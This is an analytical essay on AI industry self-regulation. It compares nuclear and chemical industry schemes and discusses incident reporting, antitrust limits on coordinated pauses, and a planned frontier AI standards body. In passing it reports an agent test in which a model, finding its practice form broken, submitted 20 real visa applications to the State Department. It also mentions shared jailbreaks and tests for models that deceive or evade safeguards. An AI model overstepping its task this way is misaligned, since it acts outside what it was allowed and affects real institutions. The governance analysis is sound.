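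About every two years, INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants spend a couple of weeks at each site. They watch crews at work, question staff and examine maintenance. INPO then sends the plant's management a confidential report and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but the chief executives learn one another's results at an annual meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing.

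In an interview in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, called this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." INPO can be intrusive partly because its findings stay private. A plant manager who would say little to a government inspector may be more open with an engineer from another company who has had the same problem.

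A poor rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Insurers also refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor, according to Camacho. Reddy, in an essay on insurance for AI, explains that the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if a major accident costs more than private insurance covers, so each has a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

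INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored INPO in private risked action by the NRC.

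### How much credit INPO deserves

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known account of INPO. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so every company's future depended on the worst operator. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and concluded that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful. Interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on managers, but weaker evidence of how much safer the plants became as a result.

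Meltdowns are too rare to show a trend, so analysts also look at automatic shutdowns, which occur when a reactor's protective systems detect a problem. By the industry's own figures, a typical American reactor had about seven a year in the early 1980s, and by 2010 most had none in a typical year. According to Camacho, a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

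Cost savings also help explain why nuclear companies cooperated. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so advice that prevents one pays for itself. By contrast, in the earlier safeguard example, an AI company that acted alone lost more than it gained.

Other writers give more credit to the government. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the added regulation and enforcement after the accident, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* points to the NRC's reforms between 1979 and 1985. After an earlier accident, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC started a research programme that led to new fire safety rules in 1980, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025).

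INPO's influence is hard to separate from the NRC's, because every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and answers to the NRC. Both can also miss serious problems. In 2002, after years of inspections by both organizations, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

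INPO now has trouble attracting new companies. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though several others said they might join later. An industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers have not experienced INPO's benefits and tend to see it as more bureaucracy. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason for fewer government inspections. If the NRC relies more on INPO while new companies stay outside it, those companies could receive less scrutiny from both.

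### When chemical companies checked themselves

The chemical industry is a better test of voluntary cooperation because many companies did not take part. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

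The programme had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, and companies exchanged advice at workshops. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

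Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and did not improve faster. In one analysis, they improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant difference, but it had little chance of detecting an effect because few companies joined or left. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

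Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but the comparison with non-members shows that it would be wrong to call Responsible Care a success on that basis. People use the same reasoning when they credit CAST with the fall in aviation deaths. Responsible Care's members may still have improved in ways that emissions do not measure, such as preparing for emergencies, or the programme may have drawn attention to non-members and pushed them to improve.

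King and Lenox thought some companies had joined the programme to benefit from its reputation without making much effort. They suggested that effective self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can check performance and impose sanctions. By 2002 the chemical association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal report had credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

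### Which of these conditions AI companies have

The table compares the three older industries with AI on five conditions that could explain their different results.

| Condition | Airlines | Nuclear power | Chemicals, 1989–1996 | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common accident types | Yes | Yes | Partly, because products vary | A few are emerging |
| Regulator behind the scheme | FAA | NRC | None enforcing the programme | New and incomplete laws |
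| Protection for reporters | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Confidential inspections | Self-assessments sent only to the association | Mostly private agreements |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Very strong | Very strong | Growing |
| Outside inspection | Yes | By INPO and the NRC | Not required | Limited and mostly voluntary |

AI agents have begun to fail in recognisable ways. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which a model the company was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one online. Other developers could check whether their own agents do the same when a practice page breaks. CAST handles this kind of specific, repeatable fault well.

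Broad labels are less useful. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) mentions a scheme that sorted AI incidents into failures of specification, robustness and assurance. "Robustness" covers far more than "flight into terrain", and an engineer could not design a single repair for it. Some systemic risks, such as many employers' models rejecting the same applicants, would not look like accidents.

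AI regulation is growing, but it does not yet support sharing safety information as the FAA does in aviation and the NRC does in nuclear power. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or ensure that other developers learn from the incident. After an American air accident, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can examine flight records and interview staff, and the FAA can turn the board's findings into rules.

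In October the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The next day, three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for incidents, but Hoefer notes that it is voluntary. The task force could become the authority behind an industry scheme, but it has a much shorter record and a less settled role than the NRC had when INPO began.

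Protecting those who report AI incidents would be harder to justify than protecting pilots, because immunity is riskier when the authorities have no other way to find out what happened. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's break-ins. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray off course without the pilot's help, while the public learned about the AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them.

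A narrower version could answer part of this objection. NASA's scheme protects the pilot who reports a mistake but does not protect the airline from every consequence. An AI scheme could protect engineers who report near misses while leaving their employer responsible for any harm. It could also copy the FAA's exceptions for reckless conduct and falsification. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours (legal rules that protect defined conduct from liability) for companies that report early and candidly. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal to improve the EU's AI rules by separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigators, as in aviation.

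SAFE would also need competitors to trust whoever receives the reports. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations were backing the idea by 11 August, and that it would require participating companies to disclose certain agent failures and keep detailed records of them. SAFE's draft calls for neutral governance, but Accascina objects that the participating organisations would run it and governments would only observe, so it would lack a public body like NASA. Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, so that developers outside the group can use them.

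AI companies increasingly share a reputation. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj calls them hostages of one another and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. The argument persuasively explains why companies might cooperate, but chemical companies had the same motive after Bhopal. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public perceptions without fixing the underlying problem.

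The clearest difference between INPO and the early Responsible Care programme is that only INPO inspected its members. The Frontier Model Forum most resembles the chemical companies in this respect, because it has announced no regular inspections, ratings or penalties for members. The comparison is imperfect, since the Forum exists to exchange information and has never claimed to be a regulator. Engineers from rival companies could still visit members and check the improvements they report, as INPO's teams do.

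### Whether AI has enough data to learn from

CAST could draw on decades of accident records when it started, but AI developers have had capable agents for only a few years. They also replace their models every few months, so a fault in one model may disappear in the next. Lessons about an aircraft stay useful for much longer because airlines can fly the same type for 30 years.

The nuclear companies founded INPO after one major accident, rather than waiting for decades of them, and learned mostly from inspections and smaller events. AI companies may have many such events to study. *AI giants probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (nuclear-news, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had acted in ways experts considered problematic. The report relied on unnamed sources, and some of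 the cases came from exercises designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the number is weak evidence of how often models fail in normal use.

Companies also have relevant records that they do not call incident reports. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, these include user complaints and bug reports, and product liability may make companies reluctant to collect incidents more formally. Much of the missing data may therefore exist inside companies, in forms that competitors cannot see or compare.

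Unlike air accident investigators, AI developers can repeat the event they are investigating. To find out whether the broken practice form caused Anthropic's model to look for the real one, researchers could run the same task 1,000 times with a working form and 1,000 times with a broken one. They could then give the test to other developers, who could try it on their own models that day. The failure rate they measured would soon be out of date, but a precaution such as blocking test agents from live government websites would still work after the developer replaced the model.

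## How antitrust law limits cooperation between AI companies

Before a developer shares a test for a new kind of AI failure with competitors, its lawyers may want to check that antitrust law allows this. Antitrust law, called competition law in many other countries, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. It mainly protects customers, who would pay more or get worse products if companies stopped competing. It can also obstruct agreements on precautions that no company will take alone.

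Most exchanges of safety information carry little legal risk, but agreements to hold back products carry much more. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies had made such an agreement.

### Two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only where there is an agreement, though an unwritten understanding can count as one. Two developers that independently decide to delay a model don't break this rule, even if each is watching the other.

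Once a plaintiff has shown that competitors made an agreement, a court applies one of two tests. As Felstead explains, courts usually condemn outright agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Lawyers call such agreements illegal *per se*, or in themselves, because the court does not ask whether they did harm or whether the companies meant well. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

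Safety is a difficult argument to make under either legal test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would therefore do better to argue that together they can build a better safety test than any of them could alone, instead of arguing that competition is dangerous.

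Courts do make allowances for products that cannot exist without some agreement between competitors. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case on college sport, in which the Court noted that teams must agree on the size of the field and the number of players before they can compete. AI developers would struggle to argue that they need to agree on release dates, since they already sell models without doing so.

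The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, but only the Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most of the cases and can claim three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal agreement had made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million people for a year, their losses would total $240 million, and the companies could owe $720 million. A company whose warning mainly helps its rivals has little reason to accept even a small risk of such liability.

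### From sharing a jailbreak to agreeing a pause

The table places four kinds of cooperation on this scale, drawing largely on Felstead's analysis.

| Cooperation | Likely test | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a jailbreak | Rule of reason | Low | Adding details of customers, prices or future products |
| Agreeing on a common safety test | Rule of reason | Low | Promising one another not to sell models that fail it |
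| Sharing release plans | Usually rule of reason | Substantial | Signs that a company changed its plans in response |
| Agreeing to pause | Probably illegal *per se* | High | No specific danger and no end date |

Sharing a jailbreak reveals a flaw in a product but not what a competitor plans to sell or charge. Felstead doubts that sharing incident reports or testing each other's models would raise serious antitrust concerns, and thinks courts would probably uphold most such cooperation.

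Companies that develop shared tests can get extra protection from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to companies that do joint research under a contract. If the companies notify the authorities of their project, they can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, which would be $240 million instead of $720 million in the example above. Just Security argues that this will seldom help with AI risks, because urgent exchanges leave no time for a formal contract. That is true when an engineer wants to call a rival about a flaw found that morning, but the law is much better suited to a benchmark like AILuminate, which takes many months to build.

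Sharing release plans carries more legal risk. If one developer tells another that its next model will not be ready until March, the other can safely postpone its own launch, and customers wait longer even though the two made no formal agreement. The 1993 law does not protect exchanges about sales or marketing that are not reasonably required for the joint research.

Safety warnings can also accidentally reveal release plans. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may tell each other about dangerous capabilities in new models. A warning that an unreleased model can break into power grids also reveals that a more capable model exists and may be on sale soon. The sender could describe the capability without giving the model's name or launch date, though competitors might still guess them.

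### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Antitrust law treats the same precaution differently depending on how companies arrive at it, and a pause is the clearest example. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme that begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a company's model fails, the company stops training and deploying it. The other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models, and none of them publishes related research. They then study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

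Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and Felstead assessed each under section 1.

| Version | Why company B pauses after A's model fails | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | B decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | B's contract with the other developers requires it | Considerable risk that a court will condemn it outright |
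| Mutual auditor | B has promised an outside auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Still risky, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation requires it | No violation |

B's customers could wait equally long for a new model in all four cases, but the cases differ in who made the decision. When pausing is voluntary, B can still release its model and win A's customers, and section 1 protects that freedom. A pausing requirement means the government has decided that the danger justifies the wait.

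A and B each sign a contract with the auditor and not with each other, but a court could still treat the arrangement as a joint restriction on output, because one company's failed test would stop another company's product. Felstead thinks it would help if the auditor were independent and the tests objective, so that the companies had no discretion over when to stop.

Companies face the least antitrust risk when they act on their own, but they then have the least assurance about what the others will do. In the earlier safeguard example, even with a penalty for holdouts, a company needed to be more than two-thirds confident that the others would cooperate for joining to make sense. A binding contract could provide that confidence, but it is the form of cooperation that courts are most likely to condemn.

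OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like ability across any intellectual task) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a competitor presumably requires the competitor's consent, and the charter mentions working out details in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead thinks such an agreement could violate section 1, although the promise is so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

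### What the 2026 bill would allow

On 23 July 2026 two senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, introduced a bill to protect companies that cooperate on certain AI risks (S. 5105, with H.R. 9914 as its counterpart in the House). It follows the model of the antitrust exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

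- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by certain foreign countries, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to affect security or public health and safety
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
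- AI that improves its own or other systems' abilities and so creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those countries

According to Just Security, the countries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The list leaves out some systemic risks, such as many employers' models rejecting the same job applicants. Companies that wanted to compare those errors would have to rely on existing law, which would probably allow it if they didn't discuss commercial plans.

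For the listed risks, companies could exchange information and assistance, including software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. The exemption for delays is the larger change. Felstead quotes a 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the bill's sponsors, that exempted only information and assistance.

Suppose two developers discover that their unreleased models could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and they want to delay release for three months while they build safeguards. Under the bill, they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the Department's approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the delay. It also keeps the notice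 secret, so customers might never learn that the companies had agreed to wait.

If a customer sued, the bill would give the companies an affirmative defence, which they would have to raise themselves. They would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. No more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did could serve another purpose. An email in which a sales manager welcomed the extra months of income from the old model could damage the defence. This burden of proof protects customers, but the companies might have to defend themselves in court before they benefited from the exemption.

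A company that received information would have to use it for security purposes and have reasonable controls to limit other uses. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that fell outside the exemption. The court could stop even companies that had acted in good faith if the government showed that their actions were likely to increase AI risks overall. That might happen if a delay by American developers gave a careless foreign developer time to release a more dangerous model.

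A summary of the bill from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation among the practices that would stay illegal, but the bill's text applies that list only to the exemption for sharing information. The difference probably matters little for price-fixing, which would not reduce a security risk, but it could matter for boycotts. The exemption for delays appears to let several developers agree to offer their new models only to trusted partners, which would be a joint refusal to sell to everyone else.

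Supporters have such limited releases in mind. Just Security points out that a company trying to copy American models needs access to only one of several comparable ones, so a limited release works only if all the developers of such models limit theirs too. The article also describes an executive order that asks developers to give the government 30 days to review new models before release. Several companies might prefer to allow more time, but each could lose customers by doing so alone, and agreeing to do so together could violate antitrust law.

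Members of both parties support the bill, and 14 organisations have endorsed it, according to a press release from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Google is the only frontier developer among the 14. Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, also endorsed the bill. Its president said that removing antitrust barriers to sharing information about hostile AI threats would protect critical infrastructure and patients. Congress had not enacted an exemption by mid-September, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still debating whether companies needed one.

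### From an essay to a lawsuit

The argument became more urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and he wanted democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace together. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said government mediation would help and companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

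Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Musk also responded favourably to the essay.

On 18 September, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that such a slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

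The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also uses Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

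The subscribers do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their legal theory does not depend on that claim, because good motives would not be a defense for an agreement that a court condemned outright. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. US law generally protects competitors that lobby together for a new law, even one that would slow them all down.

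The subscribers may find it hardest to prove that the companies made an agreement. Praising a rival's proposal does not commit a company to follow it, and developers can work together for weeks on safety tests without promising to delay a model. A court would ask what each company had agreed to do, and the subscribers would also have to show that their subscriptions lost value as a result. Levine (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that no court had certified the case as a class action by 3 October, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent other subscribers.

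Even an unsuccessful suit could make companies more secretive. If asking whether cooperation is lawful can become evidence of guilt, a cautious company might ask the government privately instead of raising the question in public, or drop the idea of cooperating.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law based on five principles, including risk assessments, outside auditing, evaluators working inside companies, and control over the pace of development. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also described steps that Anthropic was taking by itself in the meantime. The law and Anthropic's own steps correspond to a pausing requirement and voluntary pausing, the two versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme with the least antitrust risk. Neither requires a promise from a competitor.

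### Whether companies need an exemption

People who favour an exemption argue that fear of liability prevents useful cooperation even where the law would allow it. Under the rule of reason, whether cooperation is legal depends on the facts of each case, so a company's lawyers may take weeks to approve a conversation between two engineers. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance, cautious lawyers at the leading companies were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation" between ordinary employees. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may avoid such conversations altogether.

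Other specialists think existing law is good enough. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the release of AI needed special protection, and published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert acknowledged that fear of lawsuits might deter some useful cooperation but saw little reason for a special exception, and suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under current law. Another preferred to regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep it safe.

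Most of the experts rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, or at least saw value in it. The Chamber does not report how many people it asked, so the answers don't show how common these views are among experts. One expert doubted that regulators are allowed to weigh a benefit such as safety against harm to competition, given the Supreme Court's ruling on the engineers. The expert still wanted guidance, partly because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

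Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a planned project. The Department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Felstead found that no frontier developer had yet asked for a letter, possibly because an unclear answer would leave the developer worse off than not asking. According to Just Security, the procedure often takes months, which is too slow for responding to a jailbreak that attackers are already using.

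General guidance would be quicker to use. The two agencies published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines described "safety zones", including one for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less and one for joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. The largest AI developers would rarely have qualified for either. The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement, and in April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. When Just Security's article appeared that summer, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI risks. A European Union regulation gives companies more certainty about joint research by exempting some agreements in advance, and Felstead suggests studying it as a model.

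The agencies can promise in guidance not to sue, but they cannot stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, as the *Buist* case illustrates. In April 2014 the two agencies stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. This is a strong argument for protecting warnings about AI by law, especially as the bill would probably legalise little that a court would otherwise find illegal.

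The case for exempting agreements to delay is weaker, because they do restrict competition and could serve the companies that make them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. One of the Chamber's experts also noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

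A slowdown could be profitable. If four companies that each released a new model every six months agreed to release one a year, they could save much of the cost of training while their subscribers kept paying the same price. But the agreement would help them less if other developers did not join, because smaller rivals and Chinese companies would have an extra six months to catch up. The objection is therefore strongest when the leading companies also support rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

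Felstead would allow joint pauses only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process tied to a specific danger. The bill requires companies to name the danger, but it sets no time limit and keeps their notice from the public. Congress could address part of this objection by limiting each delay to a few months and disclosing each agreement, but not its technical details, once the danger has passed.

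### Evidence that the law has stopped an exchange

Meserole's statement to Congress about the Forum's members and distillation is still the best evidence that antitrust law has prevented a particular exchange. According to Meserole, the members did not discuss how to counter the copying, but this does not prove that the law would have forbidden the discussion.

Other evidence is less specific. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their lawyers' antitrust worries for limited cooperation. The Forum took about a year to agree on its sharing rules and spent part of that time on legal work. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the two agencies found in 2014 that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing information about threats with competitors.

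Yet rivals have cooperated a good deal under current law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Forum members have exchanged jailbreaks, and OpenAI worked with two competitors for weeks in 2026 without waiting for an exemption. Neither Felstead nor Just Security cites a case of an American authority taking action against AI developers for sharing safety information.

Companies may also find it easier to blame the law than to admit they don't want to help a competitor. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk.

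The effect of legal protection may also depend on who is sharing. Uncertainty over the 2015 cybersecurity Act seems to have troubled newcomers more than organisations that already exchanged warnings. If AI companies behave the same way, an exemption would help start-ups and smaller developers that have no established channel more than it would help the Forum's six members.

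## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create a standards body that would set common safety rules without government oversight. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The report came six days after the subscribers filed their antitrust suit, which named all three companies among the defendants. The planned body is separate from SAFE, the exchange for incident reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August.

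Members of the Frontier Model Forum can tell each other about a danger, but nothing the Forum has published obliges them to act on it. A standards body could require its members to test their models, report incidents and fix the problems they find. The three companies based the planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has similar powers over American stockbrokers. The companies had not said which of those powers the new body would have.

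### From a federal proposal to a private plan

The idea came from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States establish a body to test the most capable models before release. Companies would pay for most of it, because the work needs a great deal of computing power and experts whom AI companies also want to hire. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of which country it came from or whether the developer let anyone download it.

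At first, developers would voluntarily hand over these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the US. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

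According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block releases, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Hassabis also wanted federal oversight, so none of the three had proposed the purely private body that their companies later planned.

The White House considered a version of Hassabis's idea. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC has no special knowledge of AI, but Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and polices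 rules for its members. In September, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would run the regulator under either model then under consideration.

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create such a body. The draft did not win enough support within the administration.

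Meta also had doubts about the plan. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed it with President Trump by phone in August. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) relays a milder account from Business Insider, which cited a White House official. In that account, Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but wanted the body's appointees to share Trump's preference for light regulation.

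Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had met regularly since July, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The companies first planned a partnership under federal supervision and turned to a private body when that effort stalled. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with its two competitors, and this work included the standards body.

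### What the companies had and had not decided

In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the Authority would set standards for testing models before launch, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Certification matters because a company that hires its own auditor can choose one who lacks the skill to find problems. Even with certification, a company could still choose the most lenient of the qualified auditors.

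These standards could set rules for some matters that the Forum either leaves to its members or handles privately. For example, if company A finds a jailbreak that also works on company B's model, the Authority might require A to report it within three days, and require B to test its own model and show an auditor that the fix worked.

The companies had not set out the Authority's enforcement powers, so it was unclear whether anyone would have to obey such a rule. They also had not settled who could join. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal in July, but Microsoft was not one of the three companies behind the new plan. In October, Microsoft proposed its own ways to strengthen safety across the industry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

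It was also uncertain whether the Authority would test models itself. Hassabis wanted a body with the staff and computers to build its own secret tests. The later plan refers to support for third-party testing, which suggests that outside laboratories would run most of the tests.

All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but the published plan does not explain how the Forum and the Authority would relate. A good reason to keep them apart is that a company may admit fewer weaknesses to an organisation that can punish it. American pilots send their confidential reports to NASA rather than the aviation regulator for the same reason.

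The Authority could also duplicate the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers already work with CAISI on tests before release. An executive order signed in June 2026 also created a voluntary federal review of national security risks (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). A developer might therefore have to submit the same model to two sets of testers in the month before launch.

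CAISI was in a weak position when Hassabis made the proposal. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn connects the centre's troubles to a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI. A private body could make up for only some of that weakness. For example, testers checking whether a model gives correct help with a nuclear weapon have to know the correct answers, many of which are classified. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a small group with security clearances help design such tests, and that the body agree in advance on how to handle classified findings. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

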